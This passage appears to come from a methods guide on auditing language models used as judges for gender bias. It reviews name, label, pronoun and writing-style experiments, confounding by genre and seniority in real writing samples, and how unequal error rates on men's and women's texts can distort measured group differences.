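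In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave no author label and swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" to "she". Feedback from all six models changed when male words became female, but not when female words became male. The swap changes the gender of the people in the essay, not its author, although a model might treat the gendered words as a hint about the author. The two directions used different essays, which could explain some of the asymmetry. Neither experiment asked for a grade or a yes/no verdict, and a model can change the tone of its feedback without changing its judgment of the essay's quality.

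Howell and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for verdicts on papers, first as a journal editor who could reject a paper immediately, and then as a reviewer who could recommend rejection. In both roles it also gave the paper a quality score from 1 to 100. The researchers combined 40 invented names with four universities, two of them prestigious, and collected 402,500 responses.

Gender had little effect on average. As editor, the model scored papers 0.2% lower under women's names than under men's, and 1.0% lower under the less prestigious universities than under Harvard and Stanford. Neither type of rejection differed significantly by gender. Reviewer rejections were 0.5 percentage points more common for the less prestigious universities, but this difference was barely statistically significant. The institution's larger effect is therefore clearer in the scores than in the yes/no decisions.

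The small average combines gaps in opposite directions. Women received more rejection recommendations than men at the less prestigious universities and fewer at the prestigious ones. Neither gap was significant on its own, but the difference between them, 1.6 percentage points, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. An auditor who gives every author the same strong credentials could miss a disadvantage that appears only when the credentials are weak.

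Naming any author, rather than none, lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points; the overall rate was 6.7%. A test that compares only "woman" and "man" versions cannot detect a change that both labels cause.

All the responses concern the same ten papers, so their number makes the study look stronger than it is. The papers had already appeared in *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, so most were probably easy to accept. The editor rejected about 10% of submissions with or without a named author, as would happen if it nearly always rejected the same paper and accepted the other nine. If so, few decisions were close enough for a name to change them.

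*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used a better mix of 252 machine-learning papers, half accepted and half rejected by a major conference. Nine models rated each paper from 1 to 10 with different authors attached. In the gender comparison, four men's and four women's names appeared with either the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Gondar in Ethiopia.

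Every model favoured authors from highly ranked institutions, but the results for gender were mixed. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to the stronger institution in 15.3% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 6.2%. When the institution was MIT, it gave the higher rating to the woman in 10.0% of comparisons and to the man in 7.8%, and the rest were ties. Mistral Small also favoured women, and Llama 3.1 8B tended to favour men.

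Both peer-review audits tested GPT-4o mini, and its small gender difference leaned towards women in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' ratings and against them in Howell and colleagues' editor scores. The fields, prompts and names all differed, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. One audit of a model clearly isn't enough to conclude that it generally favours women or men.

Ties can also hide small effects. For seven of the models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated a "soft" rating, which is the average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each. For accepted papers with MIT as the institution, Llama 3.1 70B gave men and women the same whole-number rating in 96.6% of comparisons. On soft ratings, only 24.4% of comparisons were ties, while the woman was rated higher in 40.1% and the man in 35.5%.

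Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe such differences as hidden bias. The percentages exaggerate it, because a lead of 0.01 on a ten-point scale counts as a win. The idea is still useful for yes/no questions. If a label lowers the probability of yes from 90% to 85%, the most likely answer is still yes, but an auditor with access to the probabilities can see the change.

### Labels, names and pronouns

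A sentence such as "The writer is a woman" is the clearest cue to the author's gender. A name is more natural, since most emails and applications include one, but it also suggests race, age and background. *What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) tested the advice that models including GPT-4 gave about named people in situations such as buying a car. Names associated with women and racial minorities led to worse advice, and names associated with Black women led to the worst. If an auditor compares one woman's name with one man's, a difference in the race or class the names suggest can look like gender bias. Using many names, matched for race and popularity, reduces this problem.

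Audits can also signal gender with pronouns, which lets the name stay the same. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) compared names and pronouns as gender cues on 120 real résumés. One set of prompts used 25 popular women's names and 25 popular men's names. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Riley, followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The study was published in 2026 but comes from a 2024 thesis, and its models include GPT-3.5, an early version of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

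Each model answered a yes/no question about whether to hire the candidate. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Whether a particular model showed a statistically significant difference depended on the cue:

| Model | Names | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yes (p = 0.012) | No (p = 0.26) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No (p = 0.48) | Yes (p = 0.006) |
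| LLaMA 2 13B | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| LLaMA 2 70B | No (p = 0.13) | Yes (p = 0.047) |
| LLaMA 2 7B | No (p = 0.07) | No (p = 1.0) |
| Mistral 7B | No (p = 1.0) | No (p = 0.32) |

Of the six models tested with both cues, only LLaMA 2 13B had a significant result with each. But p-values don't measure the size of the effect, and a shift from 0.13 to 0.047 may mean very little. The cues also differ in more than how clearly they indicate gender. Not everyone adds pronouns in brackets after their name, so the pronouns may also suggest something about the candidate's age, workplace or politics.

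Gerszberg and colleagues asked models about hiring and pay separately. Most of the models that were more willing to hire women also offered them less pay, although the average pay difference was small. A model's preference on one question therefore poorly predicts its preference on another, even when the résumé and cue are the same.

Young and Matthews tested the gender word and the name separately in the two models that most often gave women the less urgent level. When they changed "female" to "male" but kept the name, DeepSeek still gave women the less urgent level more often, with a ratio of 1.57. Gemini's ratio fell to 1.00, so its bias against women appeared only when the name and the gender word changed together.

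An auditor who used only the gender word would have found bias in DeepSeek and none in Gemini. The Gemini result calls for caution, partly because Young and Matthews ran Gemini's separate test through a different provider from the main test. Also, a description such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male" combines a woman's name with a man's label, so the two cues may have worked against each other.

They also replaced names with others of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This is a placebo cue, because the new name gives the model no new information about gender. An audit of writing judgments could use the same check. If changing Emily to Sarah alters as many verdicts as changing Emily to Jacob, those changes are not evidence that the model is reacting to gender. If only the change to Jacob moves verdicts consistently in one direction, gender is a much more likely explanation.

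## The same content in a different style

A second kind of experiment can detect a penalty on a style that more women than men use, which a label swap misses. The auditor writes each text in two styles with the same content, leaves out the author label, and compares the model's yes/no answers.

Keeping the content the same is the difficult part. Changing "The figures are wrong" to "I think the figures may be wrong" softens the tone but also changes how sure the writer claims to be.

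Auditors choose which features to vary based on research on women's and men's language, much of which goes back to the linguist Robin Lakoff's 1973 work. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, associate four features with women: hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" or "our" instead of "I" or "my". They associate men with direct statements, "I" and "my", neutral adjectives, and more quantifiers and determiners ("two", "some", "these").

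The evidence behind these associations is uneven. Van Koevering and Field write that women use tag questions about twice as often as men, but the two studies they cite analyse film dialogue. Hedging has better support, although the difference can be small. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. Women used more hedging verbs, while men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs such as "might". In the programming prompts that Janzen and colleagues collected, women used more of these modal verbs, so a feature that is typical of women in one setting may not be in another.

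### Rewritten prompts and the replies they get

Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for help with workplace writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 wrote a women-associated and a men-associated version of each request. One request became "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" in one version and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal" in the other.

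Four models then answered both versions: GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model. All four are well behind current models. The main experiment measured the replies users would get. No model judged the user's own text, so the results concern unequal help rather than unequal judgment.

Human raters compared 60 of the rewritten prompts with the originals, and the majority found that 57 still asked for the same thing. But a rewrite can ask for the same thing and still change the content. In one original, a student says that they did most of their homework correctly and got no credit. In the women-associated version, the student says they "sort of" did most of it correctly and calls the missing credit a "slight issue", which makes them sound less sure of having a case.

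Raters also found the women-associated versions less realistic, scoring them 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real prompts. The women-associated versions in the email category averaged nine hedges each. Few women write like that, so a model might respond differently because the prompt is odd.

Van Koevering and Field describe the replies to the women-associated versions as shorter, less sophisticated and less formal. The evidence for length is the weakest, because word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. Shorter words and easier sentences appeared in more of the models, mainly in emails and job applications. They measured formality only in GPT-4's replies, using a scale based on the balance of noun-like and verb-like words. Emails scored 60.2 for the women-associated version and 63.1 for the men-associated one,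 and job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7. For resignation letters, the main text reports a significant difference in formality, but the appendix reports none. In all three categories, the replies to the two versions were equally polite, even though the prompts differed in politeness.

A model may copy the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this, noting that the complexity of a prompt explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies, and its formality explained even less. But a weak tendency to copy could be enough to explain the difference in the replies, since the two versions of the prompts differed by 15 points in formality and the email replies by only about three. A request to write something "together" may also get a chatty opening, such as "I'd be happy to help", which makes the whole reply less formal even if the email is the same.

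A further experiment added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The name had no significant effect on the length or complexity of the replies, whichever style the prompt used. Replies to the women-associated version were still easier to read, but only by about a third to half of a US school grade, and the difference in email length was no longer significant. These results don't rule out name bias in a judge model, because a name could change the model's verdict on a letter without changing how it would write one.

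Van Koevering and Field also looked inside the small Llama model. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier correctly identified a prompt's style 98.8% of the time and the gender of the sign-off name 71.7% of the time. Both signals were clearest at the same layer. The paper's abstract treats this as a hint that the model handles style and explicit gender by a shared mechanism, but the analysis describes the two signals as largely independent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model identifies users who hedge as women.

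The appendix reports a small test with GPT-4 as the judge, which is closer to an audit of verdicts. GPT-4 compared pairs of documents it had written in reply to the two versions of a prompt, and either named the author who seemed more competent, senior, smart and powerful or called a tie.

| Quality | Men-associated prompt | Women-associated prompt | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 25 | 11 | 67 |
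| Smart | 28 | 13 | 64 |
| Senior | 45 | 34 | 26 |
| Powerful | 39 | 34 | 32 |

If GPT-4 had no preference, leads as large as those on competence and smartness would each arise by chance about 3% of the time. The leads on seniority and power could easily be due to chance. The run was incomplete, covering 78 job applications, 27 resignation letters and no emails, and GPT-4 judged each pair only once. The results suggest that a user's phrasing could harm them indirectly, by leading to a slightly weaker letter that makes them seem less able. They don't show how a judge model would treat text that a woman wrote herself.

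Janzen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with programming. They gave models five standard problems, each in several versions. Three versions used stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral wording, and in two others the user introduced themselves as "Jack" or "Sarah". The code passed its tests 54% to 57% of the time in every version. Feminine wording produced longer code that scored higher for ease of maintenance, while masculine and neutral wording produced more compact code that scored higher on a general style checker.

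The wording may have changed the task. The masculine adjectives emphasised performance and efficiency, while the feminine ones emphasised clarity and collaboration. A model that writes longer, more maintainable code when a programmer asks for clear code is following the request.

Models then reviewed the code while playing a male, a female or a neutral reviewer. Only the "male" reviewers approved code from feminine prompts significantly more often, and that result only just reached significance (p = 0.049). One such result among three reviewer roles is weak evidence. The approvals may also have been correct, since the code itself differed.

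### Hedged and confident versions of one answer

Experiments that ask a model to score the rewritten text itself are more relevant to yes/no judgments. Kharchenko and colleagues collected 100 interview questions for software jobs and prepared a hedged and a confident answer to each. In simulated interviews of ten questions, seven models scored the answers on a five-point scale and then decided whether the candidate should advance. Each model ran 20 interviews with hedged answers and 20 with confident ones.

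Hedged answers averaged 2.61, 20% lower than the 3.28 average for confident ones. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is apparently the difference divided by the lower score. Every model scored hedged answers lower, and candidates who hedged were less likely to advance.

The models' explanations suggest that they treated hedging as a sign of lower ability. Explanations from Llama 70B, the model with the largest difference, included praise for clarity in eight of the 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. They described seven of the confident candidates as having at least a basic technical understanding, but only two of the hedging ones.

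Kharchenko and colleagues checked by hand that each pair contained the same facts, but some of their examples still differ in what the candidate claims. In a prompt intended to reduce the bias, they tell the model to equally rate a candidate who knows how to use Python and SQL and one who is "fairly comfortable" using them. In another example, the confident candidate has learned about the company's recent expansion, while the hedging one believes they "saw something about" it. An interviewer could reasonably prefer the confident answer in both cases.

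The effect also appears outside interviews. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that words expressing certainty or doubt changed the verdicts of all the judge models tested. More capable models were less affected when judging how well an answer followed instructions, but GPT-4o was still vulnerable to expressions of doubt when judging factual answers.

The largest and most recent test, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), follows up the peer-review audit described earlier. It used 504 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, with instructions to preserve the claims and evidence. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident ones. The confident versions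 also had more boosters, words such as "clearly" that stress certainty. Six models reviewed each version separately on a ten-point scale, and a score above 4.5 counted as an acceptance.

| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
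| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models favoured the confident version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the acceptance rate was 18 percentage points higher for confident papers than for cautious ones. Gemma 3 also had a strong preference, but its average scores were so far above the threshold that almost no decisions changed. A yes/no audit of Gemma 3 would have missed this preference, which might affect decisions if the question were stricter or the papers weaker.

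Gemini changed many decisions in both directions, but much of this is probably noise, because it was the least stable of the six models when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly.

Hedges affected scores more than boosters did. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added only hedges to the confident versions, scores fell significantly in all three models they tested. Removing boosters had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models also scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above the originals. The models therefore mostly penalised caution rather than rewarding confidence.

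The rewriting did not preserve the content perfectly. An automatic check of factual consistency scored the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. Hedges caused part of the shortfall, since the cautious score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before checking. Small changes in meaning could still explain some of the preference.

In the same study, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the papers in styles typical of native and non-native English writers, both grammatical, and found little difference in the scores. When they told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and presentation, GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as it scored the non-native version higher. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was 4.3. This matters for audits of professionalism because a model that scores research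 similarly in both styles may still penalise one of them when asked about style, such as whether an email is professional.

### Bias, unequal impact or a correct reading

None of the experiments on interviews and papers gave the judge model an author's gender. If a judge model marks down hedged emails regardless of who writes them, people can agree that it does so and still disagree about whether to call it gender bias.

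One answer is that the penalty is gender bias. On this view, "professional" has come to mean the way men in senior jobs have usually written, and a model trained on workplace writing has learned both that standard and the prejudice behind it. Women may hedge to be courteous or to leave room for disagreement, and Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women hedged more even after accounting for confidence and expertise. A judge model that treats courtesy as doubt would then misjudge women's writing more often than men's. Penalizing men who hedge just as much wouldn't fix the mistake, just as applying a headscarf ban to men wouldn't make it neutral.

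The difficulty is that hedging has many causes. Non-native speakers, junior staff and careful scientists may hedge too, so a penalty on hedges alone doesn't show that gender has anything to do with it. An auditor can test for a more direct role by combining the two designs and showing each style under each label. In this invented example, the figures are yes-rates for "Is this email professional?":

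| Stated writer | Direct version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 80% | 65% |
| Woman | 80% | 55% |

Hedging costs men 15 points and women 25. The additional penalty for women is:

*(55 − 80) − (65 − 80) = −10 points*

The 15 points that everyone loses are a penalty on style. The other 10 depend on the writer's stated gender, and no definition of "professional" can justify them. If that extra penalty were zero, this test would give no evidence that the model holds women to a different standard. Van Koevering and Field used the same design with sign-off names and found no interaction between style and gender, but they measured replies rather than yes/no judgments.

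A second answer is that the penalty has an unequal impact. The rule is the same for everyone, but it disadvantages women more if they hedge more. To assess this impact, an auditor needs to establish how large the difference is and whether the rule serves a purpose that justifies it, but not what the model associates with women or why it penalises hedges. An employer who needs clear safety instructions might have a good reason to penalise hedging, while one who is hiring a researcher might not.

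The size of the impact depends on how much the groups' real writing differs, and a rewriting experiment exaggerates that difference by design. The cautious papers had 12.8 more hedges per 1,000 words than the confident ones. In the interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women used about 1.8 more than men. If the penalty grew in proportion to the number of hedges, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 18-point difference would shrink to about 2.5 points between women and men. This rough illustration combines spoken interviews with scientific papers and ignores the boosters, but it shows why a large effect of style can produce a small gap. Several gender-associated features could also add up, or partly cancel out if some of them make the model's judgments more favorable.

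The third answer is that the judge model has judged the text correctly. Professionalism depends on wording and tone, so two texts with the same content can differ in how professional they are. An email that apologises three times before making a request may serve its purpose less well than one that asks directly. Hedges also carry information, since a reader has reason to expect less of a candidate who is "fairly comfortable" with a programming language than of one who says they know it. If a judge model ignored such differences, its verdicts would be less accurate for everyone, including women who write directly.

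This defence works best for questions about style. It is much weaker for questions about competence or the quality of research, because the answer should then depend on the facts, and a model that gives a paper a lower score for the same findings has made a mistake. A model can make this mistake even when its scores agree closely with people's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confident papers, yet its scores on the original papers agreed with human reviewers' scores better than the reviewers agreed with one another.

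We don't yet know whether readers also find hedged writing less professional, because none of these experiments had people judge the quality of both versions without knowing the author's gender. Until someone collects those judgments, "unequal impact" is the safest description of a penalty that applies equally to everyone, and even that is accurate only if the groups hedge at different rates in the kind of writing tested.

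### Why removing the name does not hide gender

If an employer removes names and pronouns before giving a text to a model, the model can't react to those cues. But the style remains, along with topics and details from which the model may still infer the author's gender.

In *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 blog post, GPT-3.5 read about 300 words of a dating profile and guessed whether the author was a man or a woman. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common gender. In one check, excluding profiles with words that revealed the author's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Dating profiles are full of personal detail, but the model was still right about 80% of the time on students' essays about set topics.

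Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or family role, then had Llama 3.3 70B infer each user's gender from the rest. The model scored 0.76 on weighted F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but it correctly identified only half of the women, partly because it associated technical topics with men. Most of the information about gender was in the first 5% of a user's history, although that can still be far more text than one email.

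Accuracy figures can also mislead when one group is larger. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) removed applicants' names from 8,992 letters for a US medical training programme and changed masculine words to feminine ones, so every applicant was "she". Classifiers still identified the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. But 69% of the letters were about men, so always answering "man" would have done about as well. Alexander and colleagues therefore emphasise a measure that gives both groups equal weight, and conclude that some information about gender remains. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" were more typical of letters about women. Removing the most revealing words lowered accuracy by at most 5.5%. However, the classifiers identified the gender of the person described, not the gender of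 the letter's author.

Short professional texts probably reveal less about the author's gender. The classifier that Janzen and colleagues trained on programming prompts did only slightly better than a simple baseline when they tested it on new prompts. A model that can guess an author's gender when asked also doesn't necessarily do so, or use the guess, when it judges whether an email is professional. It may penalise hedges without connecting them to women. Whether the model penalises the hedges themselves or a gender it guessed from the style, the writer can lose the job, and removing the name would not help.

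A guess about a writer's gender can also be wrong, so bias based on that guess can affect someone of a different gender. Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *Feels Feminine to Me*, separated how feminine or masculine a text seems from who wrote it. They collected ten ratings for each of 510 blog posts, online conversations and short stories, on a scale from very feminine to very masculine. The 130 raters agreed only weakly (alpha = 0.22), though agreement rose to 0.31 among the ratings they were most confident about. Women were more likely to call a text feminine, while men and non-binary raters were more likely to call it masculine.

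Measurable features of the texts, such as emotional words and sentence structure, explained only about 11% of the variation between feminine and masculine ratings. Joyful language and pronouns made a text seem more feminine, while forceful language and adverbs made it seem more masculine, even though earlier research had associated adverbs with women. The instructions had listed some features commonly associated with each style, which may have steered the raters. Even so, their impressions only partly matched known differences between women's and men's writing.

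A judge model that penalises writing because it seems feminine would also penalise men who write that way, and spare women who don't. The gap between real women and men would be smaller than the penalty, because each group includes some people who write in each style.

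## Real writing by women and men: choosing the sample

To measure the gap between real women and men, an auditor needs texts written by authors of known gender. The auditor removes names and other direct cues, asks the judge model the same yes/no question about each text, and compares the two groups' yes-rates. This is an observational design, because the auditor observes differences in people's writing instead of creating them. It can reveal a penalty on any writing habit that differs between the groups, including habits nobody thought to test.

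Real texts by women and men can differ in many ways at once, including topic, genre, length and the writer's seniority. One group's texts may also have more of the quality being judged. Any of these differences could cause a gap in the model's answers, so a gap alone is not evidence of bias.

### How genre can create a gap

Suppose a judge model finds 80% of emails and 40% of forum posts professional, whoever wrote them. An auditor collects 200 texts by women and 200 by men, but most of the women's texts are posts and most of the men's are emails:

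| Genre | Women's texts | Yeses | Men's texts | Yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 60 | 48 (80%) | 140 | 112 (80%) |
| Forum posts | 140 | 56 (40%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Total | 200 | 104 (52%) | 200 | 136 (68%) |

The gap is −16 points, even though the model treats women and men identically within each genre.

The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means calculating the gap separately for each genre. Here it is zero for emails and zero for posts. To get a single figure, the auditor can reweight the results so that both groups have the same mix of genres:

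*adjusted gap = (share of emails × gap in emails) + (share of posts × gap in posts)*

With equal shares, each group's adjusted yes-rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%, or 60%, and the adjusted gap is zero.

Reweighting makes some texts count for more. To make the women's 60 emails stand for 100, each must count 1.67 times. If women had written only three emails, each would count 33 times, and one odd verdict could swing the result. If they had written none, no weighting would help. Gaps that run in opposite directions in different genres can also cancel out in the adjusted gap, so auditors should report the gap for each genre as well.

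Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, counted words that earlier work had found women used more, such as "I", "we" and "she", and words that men used more, such as "the" and numbers. Their sample was 127 blog entries, split almost evenly between women and men and between diaries and "filters", which comment on outside events. Without this balance, genre and gender would have been hard to separate, because men wrote nearly all the filter blogs at the time.

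In the balanced sample, women and men did not differ significantly overall in their use of either set of words. Diary entries contained more of the "female" words, whoever wrote them, and filter entries contained more of the "male" words, though this second difference was borderline (p = 0.051). Herring and Paolillo also tested the Gender Genie, a website that guessed an author's gender from similar words. It guessed gender correctly for only 45.5% of 66 of the entries, but its guesses matched the genre for 61%. The 127 entries came from 44 blogs, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference between women and men.

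### What to adjust for

Seniority can create a gap in the same way. Rosenblatt, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals*, studied how often scientists cite their own papers, a habit that can look like self-promotion. Between 2016 and 2020, male first authors cited themselves in 4.54% of their references and female first authors in 3.39%. But men had more papers to cite, with an average of 42 ten years after their first publication, compared with 30 for women. When Rosenblatt and colleagues accounted for the number of earlier papers and other factors, the rates were nearly equal, and women's were if anything slightly higher. Mishra, Fegley and colleagues (2018), in *Self-citation is the hallmark of productive authors, of any gender*, had already found in 1.6 million papers that the difference largely disappeared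 with the same adjustment.

The adjustment indicates that men were no more inclined to cite themselves than women with similar publication records. It doesn't explain why the women had published less, which Rosenblatt and colleagues attribute to unequal opportunities. Likewise, an auditor can adjust for seniority to remove its contribution to the gap, but women and men may still have had unequal chances of becoming senior.

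An auditor can also adjust for too much. If a judge model penalises hedges and women hedge more, comparing only texts with the same number of hedges will remove the penalty the auditor wants to find. It is safer to match texts on the writer's situation, such as the genre, topic and recipient, but not on wording. Length is harder to classify because it can reflect either a word limit, which is part of the situation, or rambling, which is part of the style.

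An auditor can allow for real differences in quality by comparing texts that human readers rated equally. Yang, Raković and colleagues (*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, 2025) had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays by American school students without stating the students' gender. They analysed six essay topics separately, and one of their measures compared students whose essays had the same human score. Differences between girls and boys were mostly not significant, and the few significant ones were close to zero. Scoring errors were about 0.06 points larger for girls on a six-point scale.

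This is fairly reassuring about gender, but it comes from one older model whose scores agreed only moderately with human scores. Comparing essays with the same human score also can't reveal a penalty that both the model and the human raters apply.

### Differences in positive and self-promoting language

A gap may also accurately reflect differences in how the women and men in the sample write. Much of the evidence for such differences in self-praise comes from scientific papers. In *Gender differences in how scientists present the importance of their research*, Lerchenmueller, Sorenson and Jena (2019) searched titles and abstracts for 25 positive words, such as "novel" and "excellent". They compared papers whose first and last authors (usually the main researcher and the senior scientist) were both women with papers where at least one of the two was a man. Their estimates account for the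 journal, year and field.

| Sample | Women in both positions | A man in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical articles | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Clinical articles in high-impact journals | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Life-science articles of all kinds | 11.4% | 11.5% |

The percentages are the shares of articles with at least one positive word. The difference across all life-science articles was not significant, even with about 6.2 million papers in the sample. A judge model that answered yes exactly when at least one of the 25 words appeared would make no mistakes, but it would have a gap of −2.2 points in the high-impact clinical journals and almost none across all life-science articles. To tell whether a gap is accurate, an auditor needs the base rate for the texts in the audit, because a figure from another kind of writing may be far off.

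A difference in promotional language can also be too small to affect a yes/no verdict. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, searched abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* for 139 promotional words and found an average of about 1.5 per abstract. If women used 10% fewer of these words than men, the difference would be about one word in every seven abstracts.

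But papers in elite journals are already a selected sample. *Gender differences in submission behavior exacerbate publication disparities in elite journals* surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers and found that women were less likely than men to report having submitted work to such journals, and more likely to say they hadn't submitted because their work was not novel enough. If the women who do submit are more willing than other women to call their work novel, published abstracts will understate the difference between women and men in general.

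Social media posts are also a self-selected sample. According to *Fewer women amplify their scientific voices online* (2025), a news release from the University of Michigan's School of Information, women were about 28% less likely than men to promote their papers on X. The difference was largest for productive women at top institutions. An auditor who collects posts announcing papers will miss the scientists who chose not to post. If a model called women's and men's posts boastful at similar rates, that would show only that the women and men who posted did so in similar terms.

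### Higher error rates for men's posts

The largest study of an error gap in real writing, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), used posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. Users had stated their own gender, and their mood tags provided a standard that didn't depend on other people's guesses. The final sample had 1,711,514 posts, written by 146,883 women and men between 2011 and 2019.

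The researchers tested dictionaries of emotional words, smaller models trained to recognise emotion, and nine large language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. None of them received the author's gender. The researchers asked the language models to label each post positive, negative or neutral, and converted the other tools' answers to the same labels. They counted two kinds of error: giving a post the opposite label, such as "positive" for a sad post, and calling an emotional post neutral.

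All three types of classifier had higher error rates on men's posts. Smirnov and colleagues had preregistered the analysis of the dictionaries and trained models. In that analysis, opposite labels were significantly more common for men in all 18 combinations of a classifier with positive or negative posts, and in 115 of 144 combinations of a classifier with a single mood. Error rates were never significantly higher for women's posts. All nine large language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts, but those results are exploratory because the preregistration didn't cover them. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran every model on their own computers, which ruled out the large commercial ones.

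All the classifiers judged the same posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the counts suggest. The significance tests also treated posts as independent, although users had written nearly 12 each on average. Still, a direction this consistent across so many posts is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the classifiers are at fault. A mood tag records what the writer felt, which the words may not convey. If a man writes "Got home late again" and tags it "lonely", a reader who sees only the text has little reason to guess that he felt lonely.

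Human readers also made more errors on men's writing. Smirnov and colleagues analysed an existing set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, from which the original researchers had removed the word for the emotion. Five people read each description and chose one of seven emotions. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's, an error gap of −4.2 points. When the readers' majority choice was used as their answer, the error rates were 23.4% for men's descriptions and 18.2% for women's, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

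Men may put less of their emotion into words, or readers may be better at recognising the ways women express it. The second explanation would matter for the models too, since they are often trained on people's labels. The results don't separate the two explanations, but they show that the size of an error gap depends on whose labels count as correct. If readers and a judge model both miss the same man's sadness, the model's answer is an error when checked against his label but not when checked against theirs. The writer's own label is the better standard for "Is the writer sad?", and readers' labels are better for "Does this text express sadness?"

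### How much difference an error gap can create

Unequal errors can make two groups look different when they are the same. Suppose the same share of women's and men's posts, *f*, expresses an emotion. A model misses a share *e* of the women's emotional posts and a larger share, *e* + *Δ*, of the men's. It will then detect the emotion in *f*(1 − *e*) of all the women's posts and *f*(1 − *e* − *Δ*) of all the men's. Dividing the first by the second cancels *f*, and subtracting 1 gives the apparent relative difference, which Smirnov and colleagues call the bias attribution factor:

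*k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1*

For example, suppose half of each group's posts express sadness, and a model misses 20% of the women's sad posts and 28% of the men's. It will find sadness in 40% of all the women's posts and 36% of all the men's. The formula gives 0.80 / 0.72 − 1, or 0.11, so sadness appears 11% more common in women's posts even though the two groups express it equally often.

In the TalkLife data, this factor was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood, with a maximum of about 50%. Averaged across models, it was 24% for "excited", 16% for "lonely" and 4% for "annoyed". For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite research finding that sadness in the United States rose by 40% after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

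The formula compares an all-women group with an all-men group. Most comparisons involve mixed groups, where the effect is smaller. If one group were 60% women and the other 40%, the apparent difference in the example would fall from 11% to about 2%.

It also counts only missed cases, while a yes/no judge can wrongly answer yes as well. A group's full yes-rate is:

*yes-rate = base rate × share of true cases detected + (1 − base rate) × share of other texts wrongly given a yes*

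If the model in the example also wrongly finds sadness in 10% of the women's other posts and 5% of the men's, the yes-rates become 45% and 38.5%, and the gap grows from 4 to 6.5 percentage points.

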